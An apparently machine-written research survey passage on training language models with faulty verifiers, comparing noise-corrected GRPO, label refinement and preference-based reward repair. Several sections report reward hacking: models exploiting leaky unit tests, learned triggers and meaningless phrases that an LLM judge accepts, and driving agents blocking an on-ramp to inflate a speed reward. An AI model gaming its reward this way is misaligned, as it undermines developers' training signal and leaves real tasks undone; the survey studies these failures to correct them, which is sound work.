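Under a fixed KL penalty, training for longer does not fully make up for verifier errors, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026). The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the model settles at a lower share of right answers however long it trains. Rad and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that random errors in a better-than-chance verifier only slow a model down, which suggests training for longer instead of correcting anything. But in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, two small models that learned school mathematics from rewards with artificial errors remained less accurate than without the errors, even when they used more computation to write many more answers per question.

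El Mansouri and colleagues use the same correction formula as Cai and colleagues but handle the normalisation differently:

1. They set aside 20% of the questions and corrupt half of the correct answers, by changing numbers or adding bugs to programs, which gives equal numbers of right and wrong examples.
2. They run the verifier on these examples and count its errors to estimate a and b.
3. While training on the other questions, they apply the formula to every reward and subtract the group's average.
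4. They divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have.

The estimate in step 4 is the variance of the corrected rewards minus the part that the verifier's errors add. If half the answers are right, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505. The verifier's errors account for 0.255 of this, leaving 0.25, which is the variance of the true rewards.

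Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. Subtracting the group's average then removes the a term, so the correction only multiplies everything by 1/(1 − a − b), or 1.43 in the example. A developer could get the same result by reducing the KL penalty by 30% and raising the learning rate by 43%. The correction restores the strength of the reward without changing which answers training favours.

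The table gives results with existing reward models, whose scores the researchers converted to pass or fail. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and APPS contains programming problems.

| Model and task | Reward model | a | b | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.90% | 73.20% |
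| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 8.55% | 8.68% |

Accuracy also rose in all 16 of their Dr. GRPO comparisons with artificial errors, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is less certain. With standard GRPO, the full correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.47% to 79.12% with one reward model and from 72.37% to 75.18% with the other. Using the formula without adjusting the divisor gave 72.82% and 73.13%. According to their proof, that version gives the model the same training signal as no correction, so the 3.65-point drop with the first reward model is probably chance. That drop is larger than either gain from the full correction.

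The training settings may also have exaggerated the benefit. Gupta and Joshi note that the runs did not use clipping, a standard limit on how much each update can change the model. Restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points. The main results do not include a comparison with uncorrected training under a smaller KL penalty, which would show whether estimating the error rates is worth the effort.

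For GSM8K, the estimates of a and b used 747 right and 747 wrong examples, so the standard error of 1 − a − b was about 0.02. But the wrong examples were altered copies of right answers. A reward model may detect a changed number more reliably than a mistake in the language model's own reasoning, which would make the measured a too low.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

Both methods assume that the error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, which isn't true of the leaky unit tests that Zhang studied. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a wrong program that always passes gets a corrected reward of 1.29 each time, more than the average of 1 for correct programs.

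Errors in the answer key cause a similar problem, because the verifier then rewards one wrong answer and rejects the right one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this with a mathematics dataset. Earlier researchers had built the dataset from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their work suggested that the model could learn almost as well from these labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were right. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, then removed every label that matched one. This eliminated 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

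Training on the remaining labels gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems, than training on correct labels. This was no more effective than rewarding any answer in the right format. The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from the correct ones because it already tended to give those answers. Training made it more confident in its mistakes and less likely to explore alternatives.

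Zhu and Kang then made half of the labels wrong and tested five proposed improvements to GRPO, including forward correction, which they supplied with the true error rates. None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

The average error rates hide the problem. Suppose half of the questions have a wrong key, and a fifth of the model's wrong answers to those questions match that key. Over all questions, a is about 0.1 and b about 0.5, so 1 − a − b is 0.4 and the verifier looks usable. But on the questions with a wrong key, every right answer fails, so b = 1, a = 0.2 and 1 − a − b is −0.2. The forward weights are 0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a fail, so even if the average rates are known exactly, training pushes against every right answer to those questions.

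The result also held for naturally occurring errors. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them (62%). One researcher corrected each mistake and another checked the correction. Across five models, training on the original labels gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones. Training on the original labels with forward correction still gave accuracy 5.1% to 16.3% lower, and one model did significantly worse than with no correction.

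### Changing the labels during training

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, try to repair the answer key without any true labels. They call a wrong label *inactive* if the model never produces it as an answer and *active* if it sometimes does. An inactive label wastes the question, because every attempt is marked wrong and the model has nothing to learn from. Training on an active label rewards the model for giving that wrong answer.

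Their method, *online label refinement*, relies on a pattern early in training. Learning from correctly labelled questions also makes the model better at the mislabelled ones, so the right answer often becomes the most common even where the key is wrong. After an initial period, the method replaces a question's label with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of attempts that give the most common answer has been rising.
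- The current most common answer has also been the most common one over the training history.

Suppose the answer key has 12, but 15 has been the most common answer on four passes through the data, with shares of 30%, 40%, 45% and 55%. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points per pass, so the label changes to 15. If the most common answer had switched back and forth between 15 and 18, the label would probably have stayed at 12.

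They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with 10% to 90% of the labels wrong. Refinement raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 points for inactive errors and by 3.9 points for active errors, which were wrong answers that the model produced during training. The benefit depended heavily on the error rate. With inactive errors in 10% of labels, refinement raised accuracy only from 44.5% to 44.9%, but with errors in 50% it raised accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%. The test with active errors resembles Zhu and Kang's, but here the repair helped.

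The supporting theorem assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong answer listed in the key. If the model consistently makes the same mistake, the method can replace a correct label with that mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of questions from a harder competition. In another study, which used majority answers as the only labels, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the proxy reward kept rising. Online refinement is more conservative because it keeps the original label unless both conditions hold, but a stable and increasingly common mistake would meet them.

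Another option is to ignore the verdicts most likely to be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses only a verifier's rejections and needs no estimate of its error rates. This suits verifiers such as unit tests, where failing is strong evidence of a mistake but passing proves little. It would not suit the rule-based checkers that Cai and colleagues studied, whose rejections are less reliable than their acceptances. Rejections also don't show the model what to do instead.

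### Repairing a reward from preferences

Many rewards are scores rather than right-or-wrong labels, so two error rates cannot describe their mistakes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to the reward from people's preferences. They study agents that act over many steps. For example, designers who want smooth traffic might reward driving agents for average speed, and the agents might raise the average by blocking an on-ramp.

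The method writes the true reward for each step as the proxy reward plus a correction g. A neural network calculates g from the situation before the action, the action and the situation afterwards. It can therefore separate cases that the proxy scores alike, which the adapter of Zhu, De Souza and colleagues cannot do. The repair proceeds in rounds:

1. Start with g = 0 and train a policy on the proxy reward.
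2. Record some runs of this policy and some of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system, which need not be very good.
3. Show people pairs of runs, one from each policy, and ask which they prefer.
4. Add these preferences to all the earlier ones and fit g to the whole collection.
5. Train the policy on the proxy reward plus the new g, and return to step 2.

The loss for fitting g has three terms:

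- The *preference loss* is low when the repaired reward gives a higher total to the run that people preferred.
- The *agreement penalty* applies to pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. It is the square of g's total on each run, so it discourages changes where the proxy was already right.
- The *disagreement penalty* applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It is the square of g's total on the preferred run only, so lowering the score of the worse run costs nothing.

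Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a run that blocks the ramp and 6 to a reference run, but people prefer the reference run. Under the usual model of preferences, that choice has only a 1.8% chance because the reference run scores 4 points lower. Adding 6 points to the reference run or taking 6 from the blocking run would each raise the chance to 88%. The disagreement penalty penalizes the first option heavily, so g learns to lower the reward for blocking ramps.

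This suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say account for most known cases of reward hacking. The weights on both penalties shrink over the rounds, so g can eventually correct other kinds of error too. Like Bastani's two-step estimator, the method needs fewer labels because it assumes that the proxy needs only a few changes.

On a set of benchmarks built to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or beat every alternative. It needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. It also did much better than fitting an additive correction with the standard preference method, so the gain comes partly from the penalties and the choice of runs to compare, not only from starting with a proxy.

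The evidence is limited because the preferences came from the same formula that the preference loss assumes, and real people may be less consistent. The theory also does not guarantee any saving. In a simplified setting, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a variant of the method has the same bound on total lost reward, up to a constant factor, as an earlier method that learns from preferences alone.

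### Fitting a correction once or repeatedly

The methods differ in what they update during training and in how many true labels the update requires. The last row of the table describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals.

| Method | What changes during training | New true labels during training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected GRPO | nothing | none, after 1,494 at the start |
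| Forward correction with rechecking | the estimate of b | none, but a small model rechecks about 10% of rejections |
| Online label refinement | the labels of individual questions | none |
| Preference-based repair | the whole correction g | a batch of preferences in every round |
| Alternating with a perfect verifier | the source of the reward | one for every answer, every 2 to 10 steps |

A correction fitted once can become outdated as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so a, the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. If b, the share of right answers rejected, were 0.1 for both, 1 − a − b would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and a correction that still used 0.58 would badly underestimate how weak the reward had become. However, this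 measurement compared different models rather than following one through training.

Repairs aimed at particular exploits can also leave others open. In another study in the survey, researchers retrained an LLM judge to reject meaningless phrases it had accepted. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found other phrases that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

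A correction can stop a model from exploiting an error only if it depends on the answer itself, as g does, and the new labels include examples of the exploit. Updating a and b more often would not stop the exploit, because every accepted answer would still get the same corrected reward.

In the experiment with a perfect verifier, using it every 10 steps meant that runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs used 64 questions with 16 answers each, or 1,024 answers per step. At that size, 400 steps of training would need about 41,000 true labels if the verifier were used every 10 steps, and about 205,000 if it were used every 2 steps.

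Labelling only a sample of the accepted answers would take much less labelling. If 5% of accepted answers contain an exploit, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking 60 answers every 25 steps would take 960 labels over 400 steps, fewer than noise-corrected GRPO used at the start. But one example may not be enough to fit a correction, and an exploit may spread between checks, since one in Egashira and colleagues' tests took over within about 50 steps. In a study of biased judges, models took 68 to 478 steps to exploit most of the eight biases and never exploited two of them.

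To find out how often a correction needs refitting, researchers could use tasks with a perfect verifier, such as arithmetic, and give each run only 1,600 true labels. Some runs would use them all before training, others 400 at each of four points, and others 100 at each of sixteen. They would repeat this for random errors, wrong answer keys and a trigger the model can learn, testing both a correction based on a single pair of error rates and one that depends on the answer. They would also need uncorrected runs with smaller KL penalties, since part of the correction's benefit might come just from strengthening the reward.

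Each schedule would need several runs. El Mansouri and colleagues report three pairs of GRPO runs in which both runs should have had the same training signal, yet accuracies within the pairs differed by 0.29, 0.76 and 3.65 points. These differences imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points between runs. With five runs per schedule, a 2-point difference in mean accuracy between two schedules would therefore be about twice its standard error.

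If the errors are random, fitting the correction once should work as well as refitting it, because the error rates do not change. If the model can learn a trigger for the errors, a correction with a single pair of error rates should fail however often it is refitted, but one that depends on the answer should work if it is refitted before the trigger dominates the model's answers. The longest interval between refits that still prevents a fall in true accuracy would show how often that trigger requires refitting. Repeating the test with triggers that are rarer at the start would show whether the same interval is safe for errors that a developer has not yet seen.
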